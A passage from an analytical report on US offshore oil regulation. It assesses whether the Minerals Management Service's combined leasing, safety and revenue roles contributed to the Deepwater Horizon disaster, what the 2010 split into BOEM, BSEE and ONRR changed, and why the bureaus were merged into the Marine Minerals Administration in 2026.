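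Critics pointed out that Congress let MMS pay for some of its work out of lease income, which seemed to reward the agency for allowing more drilling. Carrigan replies that the money came only from rent on leases that were not yet producing, and that Congress fixed the amount in advance. Approving wells quickly would, if anything, have reduced the rent. This answers the criticism well for drilling permits but less well for leasing, because the agency had to lease seabed before it could collect rent, although the fixed amount also weakens the incentive to lease more.

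Carrigan then turns to what Congress asked MMS about. The table counts the non-budget hearings at which staff of MMS or its successor testified. One hearing could cover several subjects. The figures come from Carrigan's later chapter, which updates the count in the dissertation the book is based on.

| Subject of hearing | 1982–1995 | 1996–2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding areas to drill | 28 | 20 | 0 |
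| Leasing | 25 | 14 | 4 |
| Environment | 41 | 13 | 8 |
| Safety regulation | 22 | 1 | 13 |
| Revenue | 24 | 20 | 1 |
| All hearings | 77 | 41 | 14 |

In the 14 years before the spill, Congress held only one hearing that dealt seriously with regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Hearings on revenue were far more hostile, though not especially numerous over MMS's history. From 1986 to 2009, the government's auditors published 34 reports mainly about the revenue division and 7 mainly about the offshore division. Carrigan argues that if MMS had been sacrificing safety to collect more money, it should at least have been good at collecting it.

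That argument is incomplete, because an agency can neglect safety for the sake of revenue and still be bad at collecting revenue. Nor does a lack of complaints show that the offshore division was doing well, since Congress hardly examined it. Carrigan similarly concedes that where disasters are rare, the industry may have serious problems even in years with few spills.

### The budget figures

Carrigan also tested whether the two divisions rose and fell together, as one might expect if they were partners in raising revenue. They did not. Between 1983 and 1997 the offshore division's budget fell by 38% after inflation, and its safety programme lost 24%. The revenue division's staff grew from 466 to 691 over the same years. Carrigan fitted this equation to the 27 annual budgets from 1983 to 2009:

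Offshore budget = 297.0 − 2.095 × R − 105.4 × A + 1.442 × (R × A)

R is the revenue division's budget, and both budgets are in millions of 2005 dollars. A is 0 before Congress's 1997 decision to let MMS use rent for the offshore division's main work, and 1 after it. Before the change, each extra dollar for the revenue division was associated with about $2.10 less for the offshore division. After it, the decrease was about 65 cents (2.095 minus 1.442). Carrigan describes the relationship as close to a zero-sum game.

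The equation shows that the budgets moved in opposite directions, but not why. It uses 27 observations and leaves out oil prices, drilling bans and everything else that changed in those years. If the divisions had only been dividing a fixed sum, the other would have lost about one dollar for each dollar one gained, not two. Something else was probably also shrinking the offshore budget, and the bans that led MMS to close its Atlantic office are an obvious candidate.

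In another test, Carrigan looked at six years in which a House oversight committee questioned MMS about its revenue work. The revenue division's budget gain relative to the offshore division was about $9.8 million a year larger around those hearings than at other times. Congress responded to poor royalty collection by giving the revenue division more money.

These findings are weaker evidence in MMS's defence than Carrigan suggests. If the revenue division drew money away from the offshore division, sharing an agency with the royalty collectors may have hurt safety even if no inspector ever thought about royalties. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* reports that Carrigan acknowledged the imbalance may have influenced the agency's priorities. But Congress could have moved money between two separate bureaus just as easily.

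Within the offshore division, Congress protected safety at first. From 1983 to 1996 the safety programme's budget shrank by about 2% a year, while the budget for leasing and environmental work shrank by nearly 6% and the budget for estimating oil reserves by 7%. From 1996 to 2009 all three grew, but safety grew by 2.3% a year and the other two by 3.7%. These figures are a rough guide to priorities, because one programme covered both leasing and environmental work. By 2009 the safety programme had roughly the same budget as in 1983 but far more deepwater wells to oversee.

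### Politicians and the public wanted drilling

Carrigan's broadest argument is that MMS did what the country asked of it. Every significant law on offshore energy or royalties that Congress passed from 1995 to 2009 aimed mainly to increase energy development or improve revenue collection. A 2006 act required MMS to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. In Gallup polling in 1990, Americans favored putting the environment ahead of economic growth by nearly four to one, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

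Even MMS's friendliness towards companies had official approval. President Clinton's programme to "reinvent" government encouraged agencies to work with the industries they regulated, and MMS won awards for doing so. In the mid-1990s MMS concentrated its inspections on small companies new to the Gulf, which many people in the industry thought were less safe, and worked with the large producers on deepwater standards. A study MMS commissioned in 1998 did not find that the small companies performed worse. Carrigan considers the policy reasonable given what people believed at the time, and a regulator concerned only with safety could have made the same choice. But the policy did incline MMS to trust companies like BP.

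*Why Agencies Fail*, a blog series on the spill, puts the main blame on Congress for the same reasons. It quotes Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who told the Senate that the "so-called danger from oil spills has simply not been proved". It also cites MMS's governing law, which called for the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and gas, subject to environmental safeguards. A separate safety bureau would have had to work under that law too.

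### Leasing was much closer to safety than revenue was

About 1,000 miles separated MMS's revenue staff in Colorado from its safety staff on the Gulf. But the staff who planned lease sales belonged to the same division as the staff who regulated the rigs, and often worked in the same offices. Carrigan acknowledges this and agrees that one would expect their goals to clash. Only the argument about politics can therefore defend MMS against the charge that leasing conflicted with safety.

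Combining two jobs in one agency doesn't determine which of them will suffer, so Carrigan asks why, if leasing and safety were in conflict, safety suffered rather than leasing. Carrigan's answer is that presidents, Congress and voters all wanted more oil.

That explains the direction in which MMS leaned, but the combined mandate could still have contributed, because political pressure and conflicting missions can work together. When the same managers are responsible for leasing and safety, politicians who want more drilling only have to ask for more leases and let the managers find the time and staff. They do not have to overrule a safety agency in public or explain why its warnings were wrong. Carrigan concedes that separation could help if it protected officials from such pressure, but doubts that it would, because politicians would still control the budget and could attack an unhelpful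 regulator as a rogue agency.

Carrigan's evidence about separate offices and computers concerns ordinary staff, and he accepts that it can't rule out a conflict among senior officials, who were responsible for both divisions. MMS's directors said that revenue took up most of their time. An inspector in Louisiana could ignore royalties, but the director who oversaw them also decided how many inspectors to ask for.

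The best evidence that MMS put leasing ahead of safety at Macondo would be a case of a manager overruling an engineer to keep drilling on schedule. The agency's environmental scientists described similar treatment, but the chief counsel's team, which interviewed MMS staff about the well, reported nothing like it among the employees who approved BP's permits. Those employees had few rules to apply and little time, and they asked few questions.

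### How much of the blame belongs to the companies?

The government now takes a kinder view of MMS than Carrigan does. In *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the July 2026 order that recombined leasing and safety, the Department of the Interior wrote that reviews had found the root causes "primarily involved operational failures by companies and operators". It added that the causes did not lie in organisational deficiencies at MMS.

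The companies were at fault. The chief counsel's team traced every technical failure to their management errors and thought that better management "would almost certainly have prevented the blowout". For example, four months before the blowout, gas entered a Transocean well in the North Sea after a barrier passed a pressure test and then failed. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but nobody appears to have shown them to the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. The investigators also thought that more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the disaster.

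But the reviews still faulted MMS. The same investigators found its regulatory structure inadequate for the risks of wells like Macondo and its staff too poorly trained to judge them. According to Legal Planet's *Plenty of blame to go around* (2011), the commission concluded that government had "failed to provide the oversight necessary to prevent these lapses". The commission also cited the agency's incentive to promote drilling, which is an organisational deficiency.

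BP's responsibility for the disaster does not reduce that of MMS. Governments regulate drilling because companies sometimes make bad decisions to save time. BP's failures were the kind MMS needed to be able to catch, so they can't show that it was a sound regulator.

The order keeps royalty collection in a separate office to avoid what the department calls conflicts of interest. But the evidence of such conflicts at MMS is weaker for royalty collection than for leasing, which the order returned to the same bureau as safety oversight.

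### A contributing cause, at most

The combined mandate was clearly not sufficient to cause a disaster on this scale. MMS had both jobs for 28 years before the Macondo blowout. By Carrigan's figures, offshore operations in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, roughly a fortieth of what escaped from this one well. The blowout required a long series of bad decisions by BP, Halliburton and Transocean.

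No one can show that the blowout would have been prevented without the combined mandate. To prevent it, a separate regulator would have had to write a strict cement rule against the industry's wishes and have enough engineers to enforce it. That is possible, but Congress showed no interest in such a regulator before 2010. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the mandate may have contributed to the 11 deaths.

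The combined mandate was probably a cause of the lack of preparation for the spill. MMS staff described pressure to meet leasing deadlines when conducting environmental reviews, and the agency let BP omit the effects of a blowout from those reviews. A tougher review might not have stopped the drilling, but it could have forced BP to plan for a leak that lasted almost three months.

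## Did splitting the offshore regulator make drilling safer?

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) on 19 May 2010, while oil was still pouring out of the Macondo well. Afterward, companies had fewer spills and the government wrote stricter safety rules. It is hard to credit the split with much of this, because several other things changed at about the same time, and the rule that may have mattered most came out while one agency still handled both leasing and safety.

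### How Salazar divided the agency

Salazar said in *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010), the Department of the Interior's press release on Secretarial Order 3299, that MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions". The order gave leasing, safety and revenue to three separate bodies, but the department took 16 months to set them all up. In June 2010 it renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) and put Michael Bromwich in charge. The revenue staff left in October 2010, but leasing and safety stayed together in BOEMRE for another year.

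| Body | Start | Main tasks | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) | October 2010 | Collecting, auditing and distributing royalties, offshore and on land | Assistant Secretary for Policy, Management and Budget |
| Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) | October 2011 | Estimating reserves, leasing, environmental review, approving companies' plans | Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management |
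| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | October 2011 | Safety rules, drilling permits, inspections, investigations, penalties, review of spill response plans | Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management |

Royalty collection now had a different assistant secretary from safety, which put the two on the third rung of the ladder of structural separation. Leasing and safety, which still shared one, reached only the second. Salazar had separated safety more from revenue than from leasing, although the record of MMS suggests that leasing was the bigger problem.

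A company that wanted to drill now dealt with each body in turn. It sent its exploration plan to BOEM, which studied the environmental effects and approved or rejected the plan. It then applied to BSEE for a drilling permit, and BSEE's engineers checked the design of the well. BSEE also reviewed the company's plan for responding to a spill, inspected the rig, and checked that the company met its environmental conditions. Once oil was flowing, ONRR collected the royalties. The jobs still overlapped a little, since BSEE's safety inspectors read the production meters for ONRR, as the National Academies noted in 2021.

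The industry disliked the extra step. In Government Executive's *Interior announces new structure for regulating deepwater drilling*, Randall Luthi, who led the National Ocean Industries Association, complained that companies would get permits from one agency but depend on another to finish the environmental review quickly.

The split also left in place the old conflict between environmental reviews and leasing deadlines. BOEM now reviewed exploration plans, but its job also included "promoting and managing the development" of offshore resources, according to Bromwich's testimony to Congress, the Department of the Interior's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* (2011). BOEM was to have a chief environmental officer to make sure that environmental concerns got proper weight, but that officer would still work for the leasing bureau. Review of spill response plans, another weakness at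 Macondo, did move to the safety bureau.

### William Reilly's objection

William Reilly, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under the first President Bush, co-chaired the National Commission that investigated the spill. He told a hearing in September 2010 that the split was an improvement but might not be enough, according to Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts*, because one department would still both collect the revenue and enforce the safety rules. He said separate cabinet-level departments did those jobs in Norway and Britain.

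Salazar replied that the new bodies reported to different senior officials. That was true of the revenue body, but not of the leasing and safety bodies. When the commission published its report in January 2011, the main complaint from Reilly and his co-chairman, Bob Graham, was that the separation fell short because those two divisions still answered to the same official below the secretary, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

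The commission wanted Congress to create a safety agency inside the Interior Department but "walled off" from leasing. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that under the commission staff's plan, the agency would not answer to the interior secretary or any other political appointee. Donald Boesch, another member of the commission, told the House Natural Resources Committee in September 2011 that the president should appoint a qualified director, with the Senate's approval, for five or six years, which is longer than a presidential term. The agency's position would have resembled that of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission inside the Department of Energy.

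This design dealt with a problem that Order 3299 did not address. Politicians who want more drilling can put pressure on a safety bureau through the officials above it, even if the bureau sells no leases. A director with a fixed term could resist for longer, but Congress would still have set the agency's budget, and a later president would eventually have chosen a new director.

Only Congress could create such a post, and it did not. Hogue writes that several bills in 2010 would at least have required the Senate to confirm the new bureaus' directors, but that none became law. The two bureaus existed only by secretarial order, so another order could merge them in July 2026.

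BSEE's main rule on preventing blowouts has changed repeatedly under successive presidents. BSEE issued it in 2016 under President Obama, relaxed parts of it in 2019 under President Trump after proposals from the industry, and revised it again in 2023 under President Biden. In February 2026, under Trump again, it proposed further changes in *Revisions to the 2023 Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Rule*. This history suggests that separating safety from leasing did little to protect safety rules from political influence. It does not prove that politics made drilling more dangerous. A National Academies committee thought that the 2019 version kept the important reforms, and elected governments are entitled to change rules.

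### Old procedures at the new bureau

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, keeps a list of federal programmes it considers at high risk of waste, fraud or mismanagement, or in need of broad reform. It added Interior's oversight of oil and gas in February 2011. Six years later, after a critical audit of BSEE, GAO expanded the entry to include the restructuring of offshore oversight.

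GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE was still investigating accidents under policies from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Those policies did not require investigators to plan their work, document evidence properly or check its quality. BSEE also had no written criteria for deciding when to warn a company and when to fine it, and it acknowledged in its planning documents that this made its enforcement inconsistent.

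BSEE had known about these problems for years. In February 2012 it announced a regulation to strengthen its investigative and enforcement powers, then dropped it in May 2013, saying other rules were more urgent. It paid a consultant to assess its oversight and later to design enforcement tools, but took no specific action on the assessment and did not adopt the tools.

In September 2010, an Interior Department board concluded that MMS's emphasis on developing oil and gas might have come at the expense of protecting the environment. BSEE responded in 2011 by creating an environmental enforcement division whose regional staff reported to a chief at headquarters instead of the regional directors. In February 2015, it put them back under the regional directors. In its audit, GAO could find no explanation in BSEE's planning documents for the change and warned that environmental concerns might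 again get too little weight. MMS's Gulf scientists had also had to persuade a regional director, but BSEE's regional directors, unlike MMS's, did not run lease sales.

BSEE's effort to modernise inspections also went badly. In 2012 its leaders began developing a way to identify the production facilities most likely to have a serious accident. They tested it in 2016 but had to stop, partly because the risk model was not useful enough. GAO reported in 2017 that headquarters had not made good use of advice from regional staff who had tried similar inspections. BSEE did start a formal programme of risk-based inspections in the Gulf in 2018.

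These audits looked mainly at policies and management, so they do not show that the rigs were unsafe. Frank Rusco, the GAO official who presented the 2017 findings, told Congress that BSEE had made much progress overall, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Still, BSEE did not sell leases or collect royalties, so a conflict between those jobs and safety cannot explain its failures.

### Inspectors, money and powers

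MMS inspectors had learned much of their job in industry-run courses. By July 2011, according to Bromwich, the agency had a national training centre and had tested its first formal curriculum on 13 new inspectors. A recruitment drive for inspectors and engineers had attracted more than 500 applications in two weeks. Bromwich planned to send inspectors out in teams once he had enough of them. Many inspectors had wanted this under MMS.

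The agency also tightened its ethics rules. Inspectors could no longer inspect a former employer's facilities, and they had to report any attempt to influence their work. In the eight months to April 2011, Gulf inspectors withdrew from more than 50 assignments under the new policy. The policy addressed conflicts of interest without a split, since the agency introduced it, along with the training, while one director still oversaw both leasing and safety.

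It is less clear how much the recruitment and training achieved. The Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls on DOI to evaluate post-Macondo staff upgrade steps* (2016) reported that the Interior Department had tried hard to hire, train and keep qualified people, but had never evaluated whether those efforts were working.

Inspectors' workloads would have fallen even without new staff, because companies were removing old platforms. In 2010, about 60 Gulf inspectors had some 65 facilities each. The National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) found that BSEE was scheduling visits to only 1,700 to 1,800 facilities a year. The same 60 inspectors could have covered those with about 30 each. It also found that the requirement to visit every facility annually still encouraged inspectors to work quickly. They worked through something like a checklist, as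 MMS's inspectors had on the Deepwater Horizon, and BSEE tended to judge inspections by the number of components they covered and violations they found.

Separation did not give the safety bureau more money or stronger penalties. In 2011 the largest fine it could impose was $40,000 a day for each violation, while a drilling operation could cost more than $1 million a day. Bromwich called this "patently inadequate" and said that only Congress could fix it properly. That year, House appropriators left out the extra $55 million in inspection fees that the department had requested. Congress later increased BSEE's funding but never adopted the commission's proposal to fund regulators from industry fees and royalties.

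The bureau also has limited authority over contractors, who do at least 80% of the work offshore. It can require leaseholders to have a safety management system but, unlike North Sea regulators, it cannot require contractors to have one. This gap matters because two contractors, Transocean and Halliburton, played a part in the Macondo disaster. In a 2016 draft report, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, warned that the reforms had not given the regulator enough power to prevent a similar disaster, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

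### The National Academies' assessment

The fullest review of the reforms is the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). Its committee could not calculate whether the risk of another catastrophe had fallen since 2010, because the necessary data did not exist for enough years. Instead, its members used their own judgement to rate 15 elements of safety, such as training and inspections, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

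They thought the industry had improved considerably and most of it was now approaching the middle of the scale. They rated the regulatory environment at about 3 and the industry's attention to safety culture lower, between 2 and 3, with large differences between companies.

The National Academies committee gave the split some credit. Its *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) lists the creation of a bureau "with a singular focus on safety" first among improvements that had together reduced risk. But in its summary, the committee attributed companies' better risk management to safety management systems, stricter rules for wells and production equipment, better training, shared data on near misses, and risk-based inspections. A combined agency could have introduced any of these, though perhaps more slowly.

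The committee was also unconvinced that the old structure had done much harm. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), another chapter of the study, states that nobody has presented "compelling evidence" that MMS or BSEE acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry. This is surprising given the inspector general's findings on gifts and job offers. It also doesn't affect the argument about conflicting missions, which never depended on improper acts.

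### Incidents before and after the split

The table below gives yearly averages of the official counts in BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics*. It leaves out 2010 and 2011, when the agency was in transition. The counts are by fiscal year, which begins in October, through 2017 and by calendar year from 2018. BSEE began operating on the first day of fiscal 2012.

| Average per year | 2007–2009, under MMS | 2012–2017, under BSEE | 2018–2025, under BSEE |
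|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 315 | 248 | 192 |
| Fires | 137 | 103 | 123 |
| Losses of well control | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Spills of at least one barrel | 65 | 22 | 14 |

Spills, which here include drilling mud and other chemicals as well as oil, fell the most. But the improvement began under MMS, when spills dropped from 73 in fiscal 2007 to 51 in 2009 and injuries dropped from 395 to 239. Injuries then rose to 310 in 2013, BSEE's second year. Over BSEE's first six years, injuries did not improve on their 2009 level.

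There was less equipment in the water each year, so raw counts can mislead. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), the study's chapter on data, counts 3,557 production platforms in the Gulf at the start of 2010 and 1,684 at the start of 2022. Spills per thousand platforms still fell, from about 14 in fiscal 2009 to about 8 a year between 2018 and 2021, but injuries per thousand platforms rose from about 67 to about 97 over the same period.

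Platforms are a poor measure of activity, however. Nearly all the platforms that companies removed stood in water less than 500 feet deep, while the number in deeper water was 73 in both years. The remaining platforms probably had more people working on them, on average, so injuries per platform could rise even if each worker was safer. Hours worked would be a better measure, but companies reported them inconsistently before 2010, so nobody can calculate a reliable injury rate for the MMS years.

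Rates for the BSEE years are better but mixed. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell considerably over the decade to 2021. In 2022, the overall injury rates in production and construction reached their highest levels since 2010, while the rate in drilling stayed near its low, according to BSEE slides quoted by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy.

A loss of well control destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, although most such events are minor. There were nine in 2013, none in fiscal 2017 and four in 2021. Companies were drilling far less by 2021, so those four amounted to almost twice the 2013 rate per hour worked. BSEE counted five in 2022, five in 2023, and none in 2024 or 2025. With numbers this small, two or three events can reverse a trend, and the National Academies called the figures inconclusive.

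Changes in reporting also make the safety record harder to interpret. In 2019 BSEE clarified which incidents companies had to report and how. Recorded accidents involving cranes and other lifting equipment rose from 111 in 2018 to 401 in 2025, and gas releases rose from 19 to 121. Fires increased too, but BSEE attributed the earlier part of that rise to minor fires, such as those in kitchens, and to the clearer rules, under which soot or charring can count as evidence of a fire. Safety may have worsened in these years, or companies may have been reporting more of the incidents that had always happened.

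Incident counts can also hide how serious the incidents were. By count, fiscal 2017 was one of the best years on record, with no losses of well control and only ten spills, but those spills totaled 16,198 barrels, more than in any other year from 2011 to 2021.

Averages also hide differences between companies. From January to 21 July 2026, inspectors in the Gulf found 1,005 violations in 1,280 facility inspections, according to BSEE figures compiled by Bud's Offshore Energy. One operator, Array, accounted for 522 of the violations but only 88 of the inspections.

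Since mid-2016, companies have also had to report failures of blowout preventers and related equipment. Reports fell from 995 in 2019 to 389 in 2021, partly because there was less drilling. Crews found more than 85% of the failures while the equipment was not in operation, mostly during maintenance or tests, which is the best time to find them. There are no comparable figures from MMS, but the reporting requirement is one of the clearer achievements of BSEE's 2016 rule.

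### Why the comparison cannot isolate the split

The effect of the split is hard to isolate, mainly because the government changed its rules before it separated leasing from safety. In autumn 2010 BOEMRE issued a stricter drilling rule and another that required safety management systems. The National Academies called the second rule potentially the most significant safety reform after the disaster. MMS had argued for such systems for years and had proposed a rule in June 2009, which the industry opposed. The same agency, still responsible for leasing, completed it within months of the blowout. The disaster seems to have been enough to overcome the opposition without a change in structure.

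The government had also stopped deepwater drilling. The foreword to the recommendations of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes a "blanket drilling moratorium" that shut down even rigs with no connection to BP. Because idle rigs do not have blowouts, the figures for 2010 and 2011 would have looked better under any regulator.

The price of oil fell by more than half between the middle of 2014 and early 2016, and companies cut back. Injuries fell from 290 in fiscal 2015 to 174 in fiscal 2016, the largest one-year drop since the split. BSEE was four years old by then, and lower activity is a more likely explanation than a delayed effect of the reorganisation.

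Companies also changed their behaviour, and the cost of the disaster to BP gave them good reason to. They spent billions of dollars on equipment for capping deepwater wells, a task that had taken almost three months at Macondo. They founded a Center for Offshore Safety to share lessons, and the American Petroleum Institute adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards. Some of this may have been a response to a tougher regulator, but much of it would probably have happened anyway.

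No disaster on the scale of Macondo occurred while the two bureaus were separate, but this is weak evidence that the reforms made drilling safer. For a rough calculation, suppose that such a blowout happens on average once every 28 years, the time between the founding of MMS and the spill, and that the risk is the same each year. The chance of having none in *t* years is then e^(−*t*/28). The bureaus were separate for about 14.75 years, so the chance of having no disaster in that time was about 59% even if nothing had improved. If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance would have been about 77%, which makes the lack of a disaster only about 1.3 times as likely as if they had done nothing. At the original rate, it would take about 84 years for the chance of having no disaster to fall to 5%. The 28-year figure is a guess from a single event, but the evidence would still be weak unless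 such disasters were much more common than that.

To estimate the effect of the split properly, a researcher would need a similar industry that went through the same shock and got the same new rules but kept a combined regulator, and there was none. The closest candidate is oil drilling on federal land, where the Bureau of Land Management continued both to lease and to inspect. But wells on land carry different risks, and the new offshore rules did not apply to them, so that comparison could not separate the effect of the split from the effect of the rules.

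## Why were the offshore bureaus merged again in 2026?

The Trump administration reunited offshore leasing and safety oversight because it wanted more drilling and seabed mining and thought the two bureaus duplicated each other's work. Congress had never written the split into law, so the administration did not need its approval. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced the plan on 3 April. On 10 July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Secretary's Order 3451, which combined the leasing bureau, BOEM, and the safety bureau, BSEE, into the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA).

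Ryan Zinke, Trump's first interior secretary, publicly considered a merger in 2017 (Northey and Stevenson, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, 2026). The Biden administration instead separated the bureaus' roles further by moving the safety rules for offshore wind from BOEM to BSEE (Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Offshore Wind Safety and Environmental Responsibilities*, 2023). A week and a half after the 2026 plan was announced, several senators still seemed not to know of it (Stevenson, *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*, 2026).

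### What Order 3451 did

The order immediately gave MMA all the staff, powers and property of both bureaus. ONRR still collects royalties under a different assistant secretary. Every BOEM and BSEE regulation stayed in force, including the rules on well control, blowout preventers and safety management systems that the government wrote after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

MMA's director has nine months, until April 2027, to decide how to organise the agency, including who has authority over safety and environmental enforcement. Burgum therefore ended the separation before anyone had decided how to protect safety inside the new agency. The director must also "expand and modernize" the inspection programme and report on it to the secretary within a year. The order does not require the director to publish the report or send it to Congress, and nobody can sue the government to enforce the order.

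### How MMA differs from MMS

MMA is not quite a revival of MMS.

| | MMS in 2010 | MMA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty collection | A division of the agency | A separate office under another assistant secretary |
| Leasing and safety | One division | One agency, with a deputy director for each |
| Safety management systems | Voluntary for companies | Compulsory |
| Staff for offshore work | About 900 | About 1,000, with 874 proposed for 2027 |
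| Facilities to oversee | Nearly 4,000 in the Gulf alone | Nearly 1,300 in all federal waters |
| Seabed mining | None | Lease sales in preparation |

With its two deputy directors, MMA has the weakest form of structural separation, which MMS lacked. But the separation looks slight. In late November 2026, BOEM's website listed the deputy for leasing as also being MMA's chief financial officer, and it listed one head for each region. If those regional heads supervise both leasing and inspections, they have the same conflict as the MMS regional directors whom environmental scientists had to persuade. Nine of the 13 leaders listed, including the director and both deputies, held their posts on an acting basis, so the arrangement may change.

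### The department's case

In the order, the Department of the Interior named better safety as the first purpose of the merger. But three months earlier, in its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the department had told Congress that the merger was "in pursuit of improving access to offshore oil, gas, and mineral resources". It also promised to "reduce regulatory burdens" by giving companies a single organisation to deal with.

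The main reason given for the merger is duplication. According to the order, BOEM and BSEE had separate leaders, administrators and computer systems, although their staff already shared offices in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. The leadership was duplicated, but the claim about computers is doubtful. The Department of the Interior (2025) wrote in its plan for a government shutdown that BSEE maintained the equipment and data for BOEM and ONRR as well as its own. The shared offices also weaken the argument, since staff in the same building can coordinate without a merger.

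The order gives no estimate of savings. The transfers that the department labels as the merger in the budget request save nothing overall and move $1 million into executive direction, which funds leadership and central management. A separate cut takes $8.3 million from executive direction. Even if the merger accounts for that entire cut, the saving is about 2% of the money available to the two bureaus in 2026.

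A simpler permit process is a more convincing benefit. The department wants a single review to cover the exploration plan and the drilling permit, which had gone to separate bureaus. It argues that having one agency follow a project from lease to platform removal would also improve safety. But MMS was a single agency too, and it still missed serious problems in both BP's plan and its permits for the Macondo well.

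The trade press reported that the industry supported the merger. In Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*, the National Ocean Industries Association blamed the two overlapping agencies for "inconsistencies and delays". The association had made a similar objection to the original split. James Noe, a lobbyist for the association, told Northey and Stevenson that oil companies had not pushed for the merger. He said the government merged the agencies because it wanted to be efficient as it worked out how to permit seabed mining. A lobbyist for a seabed mining company said that the mining industry had asked for "clearer lines of authority".

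The department's best argument is that new rules, rather than the new bureaus, made drilling safer after 2010. Much of the record supports this. A combined agency issued the rule on safety management systems, and auditors later found BSEE still using old procedures for investigating accidents. But rules can be changed. The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks" as part of the merger, yet the department had separately proposed changing the blowout rule in February 2026. The argument is a reason to expect less harm from the merger than critics fear, though it is not evidence that one agency will be safer than two.

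### The critics' case

Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators of offshore regulation warned the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight. Juliette Kayyem, who worked on the federal response to the spill, told Northey and Stevenson that when one agency handles both licensing and safety, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm". She also rejected efficiency as a goal, because safety rules are supposed to slow a dangerous industry down.

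Environmental groups made a broader charge. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* predicts a return of the "serious ethics issues and regulatory capture" at MMS. The worst of those ethical lapses were in MMS's revenue division, and MMA has no such division. NRDC also writes that the government created the two bureaus on the advice of the commission that investigated the spill, but Salazar ordered the split about eight months before the commission reported.

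On 8 July, two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democrats in Congress asked GAO to review the plan. In their letter, on the website of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026), they asked whether the department had set measurable goals, planned the transition, and kept enough staff and scientific expertise. They also asked how MMA would protect its science from outside influence and consult states and tribes about seabed mining. They did not ask whether accidents become more likely when one agency handles both leasing and safety.

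Little separated development from safety already, because both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary. The Democrats still feared that the department was "collapsing the firewall" between the two functions. BSEE also gave its own staff little protection before the merger. Justin Miller, who ran its Alaska office, wrote in a public comment in autumn 2025 that staffing was "below sustainable levels" for the work, and the administration put him on leave after the comment made news. Bikales and Lefebvre (2026), in *Alaska offshore oil safety regulator on leave after warning of staffing shortfall*, reported his absence in March, when BSEE was still a separate bureau.

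The most useful account of what the merger might lose comes from Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years and was acting director of BOEM early in the current administration. He told Northey and Stevenson that the split had put a safety official in the regular meetings between bureau heads and the department's political leaders, where under MMS offshore safety had mostly come up only after an accident. Incident statistics would not show this benefit of the split. Cruickshank thought MMA could keep it, but only if its managers wanted to, whereas the split had made it automatic.

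### Fewer staff and more work

The merger coincided with deep staff cuts. According to Northey and Stevenson, the two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in April 2026, after hundreds took buyouts or early retirement. The administration wants 874 employees in fiscal 2027. That could be enough to inspect today's platforms, since MMS had about 900 people when there were roughly three times as many platforms. But the remaining work is increasingly in deep water, and MMA has new duties.

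Northey and Stevenson report a proposed funding cut of 42%. That figure excludes the rent and fees that companies pay. With those included, the budget would fall by about 27%, from $403 million to $296 million. Funding would fall by a third for environmental work and by 37% for oil spill research, but rise by $4 million for seabed minerals.

The department also proposed to put leasing, permits and inspections under one budget heading, "Conventional Energy Operations", and to cut its funding by 21%. BSEE's safety operations had their own heading, with $157 million in 2026. Because the new heading combines safety operations with leasing, the summary tables no longer show whether a cut falls on lease sales or on inspections.

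A 2025 budget law requires more than 30 offshore lease sales. The first two drew nearly $350 million in high bids, according to the Department of the Interior's *Marine Minerals Administration* (2026). Regulators held five sales off Alaska in 20 years, and the law requires another five there by 2032. Cruickshank cautioned that more sales would not necessarily cause a staffing crisis, because most of the work comes later, if companies decide to drill, and MMA could reassign people who used to work on offshore wind.

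MMA also has to help create an industry that does not yet exist in American waters. Within a week of its founding, it proposed leasing more than 31 million acres off American Samoa for mining, with an auction planned for 19 November. MarineLink's *US Proposes Seabed Mining Lease of Blocks Off American Samoa* (2026) reports that companies would pay a royalty of 2% for the first five years and 5% after that. The territory's governor opposes deep-sea mining. In August the department proposed another sale, off the Northern Mariana Islands, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Proposes Seabed Mining Auction off Northern Mariana Islands* (2026). If mining begins, MMA will have to regulate companies it has been trying to attract.

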